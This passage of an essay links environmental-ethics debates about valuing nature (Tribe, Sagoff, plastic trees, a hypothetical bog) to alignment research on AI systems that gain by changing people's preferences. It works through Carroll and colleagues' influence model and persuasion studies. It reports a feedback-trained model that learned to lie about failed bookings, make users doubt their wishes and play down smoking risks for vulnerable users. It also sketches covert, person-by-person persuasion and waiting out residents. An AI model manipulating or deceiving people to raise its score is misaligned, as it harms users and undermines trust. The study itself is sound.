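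His deeper worry was what happens to people's sense of duty when they have to describe it as a preference. He imagines someone who feels obliged to protect a wilderness from strip mining. At first she feels for the animals and plants that the mine would destroy. She may think that killing higher animals needs a compelling reason, that destroying plants is wrong if it can be avoided without undue burden, and that some kinds of damage are wrong no matter what people stand to gain. Then she answers a survey or goes to court and finds she has to talk about people, so she says future generations will miss the wildlife or other parks will become crowded.

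Tribe thinks this translation reduces an obligation to a form of self-interest. He also thinks it wears away the limits that she would have refused to trade for anything, because analysts want everything in exchangeable units. The sum for the imagined bog has the same fault. It counts 10 units for each of the 800 people, including anyone who thinks that draining the bog would be wrong however valuable the farmland. Tribe argues that, over the long run, people who keep speaking this way will lose the feeling of obligation that first made them speak up. John Stuart Mill had trusted social pressure to keep moral feelings strong, but Tribe replies that this works less well for duties to nature, since what a community wants often conflicts with them.

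If Tribe is right, a survey of existence preferences could weaken what it measures, and so could an AI that kept asking people how much they would pay to keep a bog. But this is a prediction about psychology, and Tribe describes how the change might come about without offering evidence that it does. In *The Rights of Nature*, a reply printed in the same book as a later version of Tribe's essay, the philosopher Charles Frankel thinks the prediction rests on confusing a theory about values with the values themselves. Someone can believe that things have value only because they serve human interests and still love trees for what they are. Frankel adds that people have treated animals more humanely, and taken more care of nature, in the countries where science and utility were most popular, but he gives no figures to support this.

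### Is it a reductio?

Sagoff, then a young philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that Krieger had fashioned "something of a reductio" of the utilitarian arguments for preserving nature, meaning a refutation that derives an absurd conclusion from them. He pretended to agree with Krieger and extended the reasoning. He gave the example of a man in Oklahoma City who was tired of watering his lawn and paid $7,000 for artificial turf and phony shrubs. When a drought came, his was the only green lawn in town. By the same reasoning, Sagoff wrote, Americans should cut down Sequoia National Park, plant soybeans there and put up plastic redwoods nearer to Disneyland, where more tourists could enjoy them.

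Sagoff also rejects two obvious defences of real trees over copies. The appeal to beauty fails because a good copy has cleaner lines and clearer colours, and Mark Twain claimed to enjoy copies of the Old Masters more than the originals. Counting the interests of animals and plants, which is how Sagoff read Tribe's proposal of legal rights for natural objects, doesn't help either, because a fawn might well prefer a kennel with regular meals. Sagoff thinks such policies go wrong because they rest on wants, and that it makes little difference whose wants they are.

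The reductio succeeds only if the view that policy should satisfy preferences would justify plastic redwoods. Given the preferences people have now, it mostly wouldn't. Frankel accepts that plastic trees would be as good as real ones if they served human interests equally well, and better if the real trees harboured insects that spread a deadly sleeping sickness. But he says they are hopeless substitutes in ordinary circumstances, because they don't smell right, don't turn towards the sun and have no life of their own.

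Existence preferences widen the gap. Krieger wanted to give people the feeling of experiencing nature, and a good enough copy might do that for a visitor. The woman who never goes near the bog has no experience of it to replace. She wants the bog itself to exist, so even a lifelike copy leaves her wish unsatisfied. In his remark about forgeries, Krieger sets aside our knowledge that the painting is a fake, but she cares about whether the thing is real. Sagoff therefore went too far when he wrote that, apart from the limits of technology, no economic or utilitarian reason for preserving nature was left. Krutilla had supplied one seven years earlier, when he counted the wishes of people who just want a wild place to exist.

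Frankel's reply is also incomplete, because it relies on people's current interests. He lists things that people value in trees, but Krieger proposed changing what people value. Although no factory can make a plastic tree with a life of its own, a planner might teach people not to care whether a tree has one.

Suppose a planner tries this with the imagined bog, which is worth 8,000 units a year to the 800 people who want it and 5,000 as farmland. A campaign teaches the 800 to stop wanting the bog and to want a plastic one in the town park just as much. The plastic bog costs 1,000 units a year to maintain. The planner can now drain the real bog and produce 12,000 units a year: 8,000 from the copy and 5,000 from the farmland, less 1,000 for maintenance. This works only if the campaign makes people want the copy. If it only made the 800 indifferent to the bog, draining it would produce 5,000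 units a year, less than the 8,000 they had at the start.

Whether the campaign is an improvement depends on which wishes count. If the planner should satisfy whatever people want at the time, 12,000 is more than 8,000 and the campaign should go ahead. If only the wishes people had before the campaign count, the plastic bog is worth nothing to them, so the plan yields 4,000 units instead of 8,000 and the planner should leave the bog alone. The argument for plastic redwoods therefore works only if wishes the planner produced count as much as those the planner found. On this view, Sagoff wrote, if people's interests are not already corrupt, perhaps advertising should corrupt them, since "the more venal a desire the less it costs".

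Someone could, without contradiction, hold that produced wishes count equally and accept the result. The 800 have what they want, other people have their farmland, and by this standard the town is better off. Anyone who finds that absurd must be relying on a further belief, such as that the bog had value of its own or that the planner wronged people by changing what they cared about. The argument is strong for readers who already believe one of these things, but I doubt it should persuade anyone who has considered and rejected both. The philosophers Brian Barry and Danielle Zwarthoed later used the plastic trees to raise the same question about future generations.

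### Changing preferences as a policy tool

Economists have mostly avoided the problem by treating preferences as given. In the traditional view of George Stigler and Gary Becker, summarised in the series from Resources for the Future, tastes stay the same over time, and people behave differently because prices, technology or their own skills have changed. This matters for Krieger's proposal because people who go to a plastic park every weekend may have come to want plastic, or they may still want trees and have nowhere else to go. A planner who looked only at their behaviour could think the campaign had succeeded when it had changed nobody's mind.

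Tribe had already complained that analysts ignored how policies change what people want. He expected most of the important environmental choices of the late twentieth century to shape people's values as well as act on them. He compared an analyst who overlooked this to someone shooting at a moving target tied to his own arm.

In the same discussion at Resources for the Future, the economist Tim Brennan considers what happens when a government deliberately changes people's preferences. Suppose that firms and households would emit 100 tons of a pollutant, and that economists, using people's present preferences, calculate that the best amount is 60. Instead of imposing a tax, the government persuades people to care more about clean air, and emissions fall to 60. But people who care more about clean air would pay for more of it, so the best amount is now 40. If the government changes preferences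 again to reach 40, the best amount might become 25, and there is no obvious place to stop. A government that foresaw this might conclude that ending up at 25 would be worse than staying at 100, and that it should leave people's preferences alone.

With more precise control, the government could make people want exactly 60 tons of pollution and no less, and the target would stop moving. Brennan thinks such precision is probably unrealistic, and it would create a worse problem. A government with that much control could also make people care so little about clean air that 100 tons became the best amount, which would solve the pollution problem without removing any pollution. This is a general form of Krieger's proposal about plastic trees.

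A calculation based on preferences can't determine which target is right once the government chooses the preferences too. Brennan concludes that anyone who wants to change preferences needs an idea of the right answer that doesn't depend on what people happen to prefer. Failing that, he suggests leaving the matter to officials chosen through a fair and open democratic process. He points out that governments already shape some preferences, for example when schools teach children to be good citizens. That seems right, so the objection to Krieger can't be that it is always wrong to shape people's preferences, whether by acting on people or on what they experience, since a school that teaches children to recognise mosses does this too.

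Brennan's advice helps a government more than it helps a preference-serving AI, because such an AI has no view of the right answer that is independent of preferences. If it had such a view about the bog, it would be giving weight to the bog itself, and satisfying preferences would no longer be its only aim.

Krieger and his critics were thinking of advertising, schools and public works, which are slow and expensive and give everybody much the same message. They are also visible. People in Los Angeles could see the plastic trees from their cars and complain to the county, and a few took saws to them. The debate did not consider a planner that could shape wants cheaply, one person at a time. Such a planner could find out why one woman wanted the bog and interest her in a garden, then win over her neighbour with something different. Even without offering a plastic bog, it would have to change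 the minds of only 301 of the 800 before draining came out ahead in the sum, and it could begin with the people who were easiest to persuade. With no radio campaign and nothing to see by the road, none of them would have much reason to suspect that so many others were changing their minds too.

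## Would an AI that serves preferences have a reason to change them?

The campaign for the plastic bog made sense for the planner only because it counted the wishes the campaign had created. An AI that counted wishes in the same way would have the same reason to campaign, even if nobody had told it to change anyone's mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model for working out when such a reason exists.

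### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers usually describe an AI's task with a Markov decision process. The AI acts, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. If the reward function stands for a person's preferences, this setup assumes her preferences never change.

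Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their changing-preference model, which they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

*S* is the set of possible states of the world and *A* is the set of actions open to the AI. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" a person can be in, which covers anything that affects how she rates the AI's actions, including her beliefs and moods. *R*, with the subscript θ, gives the ratings she would make in cognitive state θ. *T* gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given their present states and the AI's action. An action can therefore change the person as well as her surroundings. In the bog case, *S* would include the bog kept and the bog drained, Θ would include wanting the bog and not wanting it, and *A* would include running a campaign.

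The same person can now rate the same event differently at different times, so a designer has to decide which ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, some of which rely on earlier or better-informed wishes and have difficulties of their own. The real-time objective is perhaps the most natural. It judges each moment by the preferences the person holds at that moment:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

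*H* is the horizon, the number of steps over which the AI adds up the ratings. The subscript θ*ₜ* means that the person as she is at step *t* gives the rating for that step. It seems fair to let the person living through a moment judge it.

In one of their examples, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being left alone at +10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the AI stops, he goes back to his old self. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and the gap then grows by 90 with every step. So over any horizon longer than two steps, an AI with the real-time objective does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeping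 him one, although he would hate the idea at the start.

A defender of the objective could reply that if the change is so bad for Bob, he should rate it far below −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that the other Bob could then raise his own ratings to match, and the two would keep making their ratings more extreme forever. The objective also assumes that a unit of satisfaction for one Bob is worth the same as a unit for the other, which philosophers dispute.

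The same numbers also describe a case in which Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired. Once she has energy, she is glad of the nudge and wants the AI to keep doing it. Many people would object to what happens to Bob but approve of what happens to Diana, even though the two cases are mathematically identical. So we cannot tell from the model's structure which kinds of influence are acceptable. Teaching children to love mosses could look the same in the model as teaching them to forget mosses.

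### When influence pays

To say that an AI changed someone's preferences, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one on which the AI does nothing. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states she passes through:

$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

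Here π is the AI's policy and π with the subscript "noop" is the policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person, so there is no incentive in this sense if the AI could do just as well without influencing her. The definition also covers influence that is only a side effect. An AI could have the incentive without representing anyone's preferences or planning to change them, if every optimal policy happens to change them.

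Their Theorem 1 covers a simple case in which a person has only two possible cognitive states, here called unshaped and shaped. She starts out unshaped, one particular action makes her shaped, and she can never change back. Nothing is left to chance. Write *r̄* for the average real-time rating per step over an endless run. The theorem says that the real-time objective creates an incentive for influence, given a long enough horizon, if some policy π satisfies

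$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{shaped}}) - \max_{\pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_{\text{unshaped}}) > \varepsilon$$

for some positive number ε. The first term is the average the AI can achieve after the change, starting from the state *s*′ that the change leads to and judged by the changed person. The second is the best average it can achieve if it never changes her, judged by her as she is.

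The proof works because changing her takes a limited number of steps, so the loss from doing it is limited. The advantage afterwards keeps growing and eventually exceeds any one-off loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, because he changes back when the AI stops, but similar reasoning explains his case.

### Would it pay to change wishes about the bog?

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe a group, with changes in the group's combined preferences replacing changes in one person's. The bog is such a case, since 800 of the 1,000 people value it at 10 units each a year, while the farmland is worth 5,000 units a year. If changing one person's wish means a one-time loss of 1 unit, changing all 800 means a loss of 800 units.

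If satisfied wishes add value and frustrated ones count for nothing, keeping the bog yields 8,000 units a year. If the AI erases the wish for the bog and drains it, only the farmland's 5,000 units remain. Making people indifferent therefore lowers the total, however long the horizon. Once 301 people have stopped caring, draining does come out ahead, by 5,000 units to 4,990. But an AI that looked ahead would not bring this about, because it would end up with 5,000 units a year instead of 8,000.

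The AI does gain by giving people another wish instead. Suppose it can make the 800 people want a digital model of the bog just as much as the bog itself, and the model takes almost nothing to maintain. The AI can then drain the bog and produce 8,000 units a year from the model and 5,000 from the farmland. The total of 13,000 is 5,000 more than before, so the condition in Theorem 1 holds, and the AI recovers the 800 units it spent in about two months.

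The answer changes if only frustrated wishes count. Keeping the bog causes 5,000 units of frustration a year, because people go without what the farmland would have given them. Draining it causes 8,000. If the AI first erases the wish for the bog and then drains it, no wish is frustrated and the total is zero. On this way of counting, merely making people indifferent to the bog is enough to favour draining it. The table gives the yearly totals, leaving out the one-off loss from changing people's wishes. In the last column, satisfied wishes are added and frustrated ones subtracted.

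| What the AI does | Only satisfied wishes count | Only frustrated wishes count | Both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the bog, changes no wishes | 8,000 | −5,000 | 3,000 |
| Drains the bog, changes no wishes | 5,000 | −8,000 | −3,000 |
| Erases the wish for the bog, drains it | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Erases the wish for farmland, keeps the bog | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Replaces the wish for the bog with one for the digital model, drains the bog | 13,000 | 0 | 13,000 |

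As long as nobody's wishes change, it makes no difference whether we count only satisfied wishes or only frustrated ones. Keeping the bog beats draining it by 3,000 units either way. The two methods differ only in where they put zero. For a person who loves the bog, the first method counts 10 units if it exists and 0 if it doesn't, while the second counts 0 and −10. But if the AI can change people's wishes, where zero is set determines whether it has a reason to make them indifferent. A designer could easily miss this and choose between the methods for convenience.

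Carroll and colleagues construct a more extreme case. A person rates being left alone by the AI 5 points above being influenced by it, whether or not it has already influenced her. But the influence makes her rate everything 20 points higher. An AI with the real-time objective will influence her, against the wishes of both her earlier and her later self, because her higher ratings raise its score. In the same way, an AI could raise its score by making the whole town easier to please.

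### Is nature a special target?

None of these sums singles out nature. Where only frustrated wishes count, the AI could also remove the conflict by erasing the wish for what the farmland would produce. If 500 people each held that wish with a strength of 10 units, erasing it would take 500 units instead of 800, so the AI would do that and the bog would stay. Where satisfied wishes add value, the AI could also make more people love the bog. Winning over the 200 who don't care would take 200 units once and add another 2,000 every year.

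The digital model still has an advantage, because it frees the bog's land for farming. If the AI can make people love the model as much as they could ever love the bog, they get the same satisfaction from it and the farmland as well. With all 1,000 people won over to either one, the bog would yield 10,000 units a year, while the model and the farmland together would yield 15,000. So the incentive works against keeping anything that takes up land or other resources people want for something else. A moss on a cliff that nobody wants to use would be in much less danger.

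An existence preference may also be easier to erase than most wishes. If an AI talked people out of wanting bread, hunger would soon make them want it again, but someone who has never seen the bog has no similar reminder to care about it. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research on how making a choice can change what people prefer, which seems to happen most often when their preferences were already weak or uncertain. Many existence preferences are probably weak or uncertain, including those of the Costa Rican taxpayers who had only just seen a film about the methane seeps.

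There would also be no victim to complain if an impersonal good disappeared after everyone had stopped wanting it. Nobody's health or income need be any worse, so nothing in people's lives would show that something had gone wrong. By contrast, when people learn to put up with a polluted river, some of them still fall ill, and their doctors may notice.

Some people would be much harder to change. *Constructive Alignment* divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. For a lifelong conservationist, wanting the bog to exist may be part of her identity, and an AI could hardly change that for 1 unit. But people like her might not save the bog. If 600 of the 800 came to love the digital model and 200 held out, draining the bog would yield 6,000 units from the model and 5,000 from the farmland. Together, that is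 still 3,000 more than the AI would get by leaving everyone alone, and the 200 would lose a bog they still cared about.

People may also object to the AI's methods. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preferences about what to prefer from preferences about how one's preferences form. A woman's wish to go on caring about wild places is the first kind, and her wish that nobody alter her preferences by stealth is the second.

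A preference-serving AI would have to count both, but with the real-time objective it would count them only while she held them. Suppose each of the 800 loses 10 units when someone tampers with their wishes, as much as a year of the bog is worth to them. The one-off loss rises from 800 to 8,800 units. At 5,000 extra units a year, the AI would still make up the loss in less than two years.

### Can AI systems change people's minds?

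All these calculations assume that an AI can change what people want, and do so using few resources. The best evidence concerns political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement, talked with one of 19 language models and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told the models to argue for a particular position, and the conversations covered 707 issues. They compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

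The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One of the most persuasive models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a short message that a model had written. The newest models in the experiments date from spring 2025, so current models may well be more persuasive than these figures suggest.

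Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring the argument to each person, as the planner imagined earlier did, made little difference. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added only 0.43 of a point on average. Models told to concentrate on information shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI whose goal was to get rid of the bog might therefore do best with a long list of claims about drainage and farm incomes, some of them false, and could use much the same list for everyone.

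People can resist such arguments better if they are warned first. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which reading a general warning helped protect participants who then talked with a model that was trying to change their views. But an AI whose score depended on changing people's minds would have no reason to provide such a warning.

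An AI can also influence people without arguing with them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people's views on policy shifted after they wrote with the help of an opinionated language model. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how. Its participants accepted only the suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A woman writing to her council about the bog might get one suggestion after another about jobs on the new farms, and she could agree with every sentence of her finished letter without ever having thought about the moss. *Reactive Writers* leaves this explanation for future experiments to test, because its own evidence does not firmly establish cause and effect.

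### Experiments on attitudes to the environment

Researchers who study AI and environmental attitudes have mostly tried to make people care more. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each spoke with a different animated character: a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed messages to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Before and afterwards, everyone looked at four pairs of product pictures and chose between more and less packaging.

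On average, people who had talked with any of the characters chose about half a reduced-packaging product more than people who had no conversation. The text chatbot made no difference. Only the beluga improved people's general attitudes to the environment by a statistically reliable amount, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. No group became more willing to donate or to support climate policies, and no group's beliefs about the seriousness of climate change shifted reliably.

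Half of the participants came back about two months later. Those assigned to the beluga still chose about two-thirds of a product more than the group without a conversation, and no other group differed reliably from that one. Some had taken part in another session in between, so this doesn't show that the effect of one conversation lasted for two months.

Other results are also mixed. *OceanChat* (2025) tested talking sea creatures. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn report that these improved people's intentions and their preferences for sustainable products, but did not make climate change feel any closer. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a personalised chatbot left people with weaker environmental intentions than a fixed message did.

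These experiments give only weak support to the idea that an AI could spread love of the bog. Choosing a shampoo with less packaging is different from wanting a wild place to exist. The beluga also spoke about its home and its pod, so people may have responded to the suffering of an animal, and a species of moss has no suffering to describe. None of the studies measured an existence preference, and none tried to make people care less about nature, which is what an AI would have to do before it drained the bog.

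### Do AI systems learn to do it by themselves?

Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade people, so the experiments measured how persuasive the models could be. A system that can change people's minds may have no tendency to do so unless someone asks.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition they gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use manipulative techniques. In another they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

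In the conversations about public policy, the model used techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, and made people more willing to sign a petition, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. In some of the studies on health and finance, telling the model to manipulate did make it more effective. So counting a system's manipulative remarks is not a reliable way to tell how much it changes people's minds.

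Even the 8.8% comes from a model that researchers had told to persuade people of a position. A preference-serving AI would have no such instruction, so it would have to learn, while trying to satisfy people, that changing them was a good way to do it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could teach a model this. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked with simulated users, who rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings over several rounds.

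In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, and sometimes to make users doubt whether they wanted it, for example by asking if they were sure about going to New York in such weather. Making users doubt is close to the case of the bog, because the model could not satisfy the wish and got better ratings by weakening it.

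In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. They rated the model more highly later in the conversation if they had gone ahead, and the model learned to play down the risks. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and it also appeared when only 2% of users rewarded it. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to recognise these users from their background and behaved harmfully only with them. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations, but these methods only partly worked, and the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

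The users were language models, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore don't measure how often this would happen with real people, or with a larger system whose developer was watching for it. They do show that training on users' approval can produce the tendency without anyone asking for it. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of users who reward bad behaviour would be enough for the same thing to happen in a company's system.

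Recommender systems, which choose what people see on video sites and social media, have had a similar incentive for years. Many learn by trial and error to maximise clicks or viewing time. Carroll and colleagues point out that each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, so these systems are in effect pursuing the real-time objective. If a user would click more after her tastes had changed, a system that plans far enough ahead has a reason to change them. Franklin and colleagues describe how this could become a loop: recommendations change what people do, this behaviour changes their tastes, and their new tastes lead to further recommendations.

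Carroll and colleagues regard it as an open question whether current recommender systems have learned harmful ways of influencing people over the long term. Optimising over a longer horizon can even remove some bad behaviour. A system that maximises only the next click will favour misleading headlines, while one that maximises clicks over a longer period will avoid them because disappointed users click less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

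A personal assistant might also keep people's wishes as they are. In a mathematical model by Tomašev and colleagues, each person has an AI assistant that keeps a picture of her values and gradually updates it. At each step, the assistant changes her values by α(*M* − *V*), where *V* is her values, *M* is the assistant's picture of them, and α is the strength of its influence. Suppose a woman's concern for wild places has fallen from 10 to 6, the assistant's picture is still 9, and α is 0.1. The assistant then raises her concern by 0.3, perhaps by continuing to send her news about bogs.

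Tomašev and colleagues worry that such assistants could lock people into outdated values. But the effect would protect the bog while it lasted, because the assistant would slow the loss of concern. This result comes from equations and simulations that assume the assistant has this kind of influence, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment with people.

### Would the change last?

Changing people's wishes about the bog would not help the AI much unless the change lasted a long time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the original shift remained. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. These effects are long-lasting by the standards of such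 research, but they are changes in belief or in agreement with a political statement. Someone can change her mind about a drainage scheme and still hold the value that led her to oppose it, that wild places should survive. The abstract values that *Constructive Alignment* describes tend to persist, and these experiments did not test whether a conversation can change them.

In the example, replacing the wish for the bog adds 5,000 units a year and each campaign uses up 800, so the AI would come out ahead with six campaigns a year but not with seven. If people's old wish returned every month, the AI would use up 9,600 units a year to gain 5,000, and it would do better to leave them alone. An AI that added up satisfaction over many years would therefore need a more lasting change than anyone has yet shown a short conversation can produce.

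A system trained on people's approval might need to change their preferences much less. If it were rated on the day the residents agreed to drain the bog, shifting their opinions by a few points for a week could be enough. The bog would already be farmland by the time their old opinions returned.

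## Could an AI get the same result by waiting?

A campaign to change people's wishes can fail or wear off, and people may object if they notice it. An AI could instead wait people out, which means leaving their preferences alone and acting once they are gone or have changed. It might still be free to drain the bog one day, because the people who want to keep it won't live forever.

Suppose the town always has 1,000 people. Each year 2% of them die or move away and newcomers take their places, most of them children who grow up there. Nobody ever changes their mind about the bog. Of the original people, 80% want it, but only 20% of newcomers do. After *t* years a share 0.98*ᵗ* of the original people is left, so the number who mind is

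$$n(t) = 800 \times 0.98^t + 200 \times (1 - 0.98^t) = 200 + 600 \times 0.98^t$$

This gives 690 people after ten years, 601 after twenty, 502 after thirty-four and 496 in year 35. Keeping the bog is then worth 4,960 units a year and draining it is worth 5,000, so the AI drains it. Of the 496 people who still want the bog, about 394 are original residents who never changed their minds. They lose because too many of the neighbours who agreed with them have died or left.

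The result depends heavily on the 20%. If newcomers care as much as their elders, the number stays at 800 and waiting achieves nothing. If half of them care, the number falls towards 500 but never below it, and the bog survives. If 40% care, the AI drains the bog in year 69.

So something has to make newcomers care less. They may have no contact with the bog, or grow up beside one that has already shrunk, or never hear of it from their schools and screens. *An exploration of intergenerational differences in wilderness values* (Rasch, 2018) describes two opposite expectations about American wilderness. One is that children who spend their time with screens will not learn to value wild places. The share of American children who watched wildlife fell from 51% in 1985 to 31% in 2010. The other is that wilderness becomes more precious as it gets scarcer. Rasch combines the two in the hypothesis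 that scarcity strengthened the attachment of each generation born up to the 1970s, and that technology then began to weaken it.

### How far attitudes change by replacement

Sociologists call this process cohort replacement, where a cohort is the people born in the same span of years. American opinion on banning communist books from public libraries is an unusually pure example. Support for a ban fell from 42% in 1972 to a quarter by 2019, but views within each cohort hardly moved, according to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* (2019). People born before 1928, the strongest supporters of a ban, went from 49% of respondents to none.

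Other changes are more mixed. Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, splits the fall in American support for laws against interracial marriage into the effects of a changing mix of cohorts and of changing views within cohorts. Between the first and second halves of the 1970s, support fell by 4.5 percentage points. The mix of cohorts accounted for 1.8 points and changed views for 2.4, with a small remainder from the two acting together. Over the next five years support fell by 4.7 points, of which the mix of cohorts accounted for 4.5. In the bog example, the whole decline comes from the changing mix of cohorts.

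*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examines how often adults change their minds for good, using surveys that questioned the same Americans three times. If people make lasting changes to their opinions, their third answer should resemble their second more than their first. If their opinions are settled and their answers only vary around them, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, the answers fitted settled opinions better. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) used a different statistical method and found settled opinions the better explanation in 71% of 536 sets of answers and lasting change in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Only three questions showed lasting change in every group surveyed,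 and all three concerned behaviour or possessions: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

These surveys followed each person for only about four years, though, and slow changes could add up over a lifetime. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer surveys that people's attitudes do change after major life transitions.

Replacement also matters more for some subjects than for others. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, compared 56 survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. Most opinions changed little. Where they did change, replacement tended to explain more of the change on subjects that people find hard to talk about, such as abortion and euthanasia. Confidence in institutions was more likely to change within cohorts. People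 can talk easily about a bog, so they may be more open to revising their views on it than on euthanasia.

### Newcomers who care more

Generational replacement can also increase support for protecting the bog. Kanagy, Humphrey and Firebaugh (1994), in *Surging Environmentalism*, analysed 8,311 American survey responses from the 1980s, when concern for the environment was growing. Younger cohorts contributed to this growth as they arrived, but rising concern across all cohorts contributed more. *Environment or economy?*, a recent comparison of 66 countries, also found that younger people more often put the environment before the economy.

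This doesn't mean that concern will keep rising as the old die. Johnson and Schwadel (2019), in *It is Not a Cohort Thing*, tried to separate the effect of being young from the effect of being born recently on American support for federal environmental spending from 1973 to 2016. Generational replacement explained little of the change in support. Young people were more supportive because they were young, which suggests that their support falls with age. If the same held for the bog, newcomers would care more at first and less as they aged, and the number who mind could stay much the same despite turnover among residents.

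Environmental concern can also fall and recover within a generation. *The development of global environmental concern during the last three decades* (Franzen and Bahr, 2024) scores concern from 0 to 100. The American average was 54.7 in 1993, 50.3 in 2010 and 54.2 in 2020. Concern in Japan and Germany followed a similar pattern, and it had risen since 2010 in almost every country that could be compared.

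A study of the western United States even suggests that losing contact with nature can make people care more. *Wildlife Value Shift Due To An Unexpected Path* describes a widespread shift between 2004 and 2018 from seeing wild animals as resources to seeing them as members of one's own community. The proposed explanation is that people in cities neither fear wild animals nor hunt them for food, and know them mostly from media that make them seem human. Even if this hypothesis is right, it gives little reason to expect people to care more about the bog, because a moss is much harder to see as a neighbour than a bear is.

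All this makes the 20% in the example look pessimistic, because it puts newcomers 60 percentage points below their elders. In 1972, the oldest and youngest groups were 30 points apart on communist books. With a gap that size, half of the newcomers would want the bog, and the AI would never drain it. But most of these surveys asked about the environment in general, which includes clean air and a stable climate. Newcomers could care about those as much as their parents did and still have no interest in one remote bog.

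Waiting may still be more reliable than a campaign. In *Why social values cannot be changed for the sake of conservation*, Manfredo, Bruskotter and colleagues (2017) argue that abrupt changes in values follow large changes in people's circumstances, and that efforts to shift values in favour of conservation are unlikely to succeed. If so, efforts to shift them the other way may fail too, but an AI that controlled people's circumstances would have less need to persuade them.

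### Losing the bog a fifth at a time

An AI could also use up the bog gradually, without waiting for anyone to become indifferent. Suppose every generation wants the bog and will put up with losing at most 20% of it, measured against the bog it grew up with. The first generation accepts a decline to 80% of the original area. The next takes that as its baseline and accepts a decline to 64%. After *k* generations the share left is

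$$0.8^k$$

which is 33% after five generations and 11% after ten. Each generation is as protective as the one before, and none of them ever accepts the loss of most of the bog.

The calculation assumes that every generation resets its baseline completely and uses up its whole allowance. Real people might do neither, since parents tell their children about the past and some places keep good maps. If the second generation measured the bog against its original area, it would see that the next loss would leave only 64% of that, and it would object. A public record of what used to be there could therefore stop the process even if people cared no more than before. It would not stop an AI from waiting out the town in the first example, where newcomers may know the bog's exact size and still not want the bog.

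### Why a rule against influence may not stop it

A designer who worried about campaigns might forbid the AI to influence what people want. In the changing-preference model, influence means a departure from the course preferences would take if the AI did nothing, which Carroll and colleagues call their natural evolution. One of the eight objectives they compare tells the AI to maximise the real-time score, written *U* with the subscript RT, on condition that it leaves this natural evolution exactly as it was:

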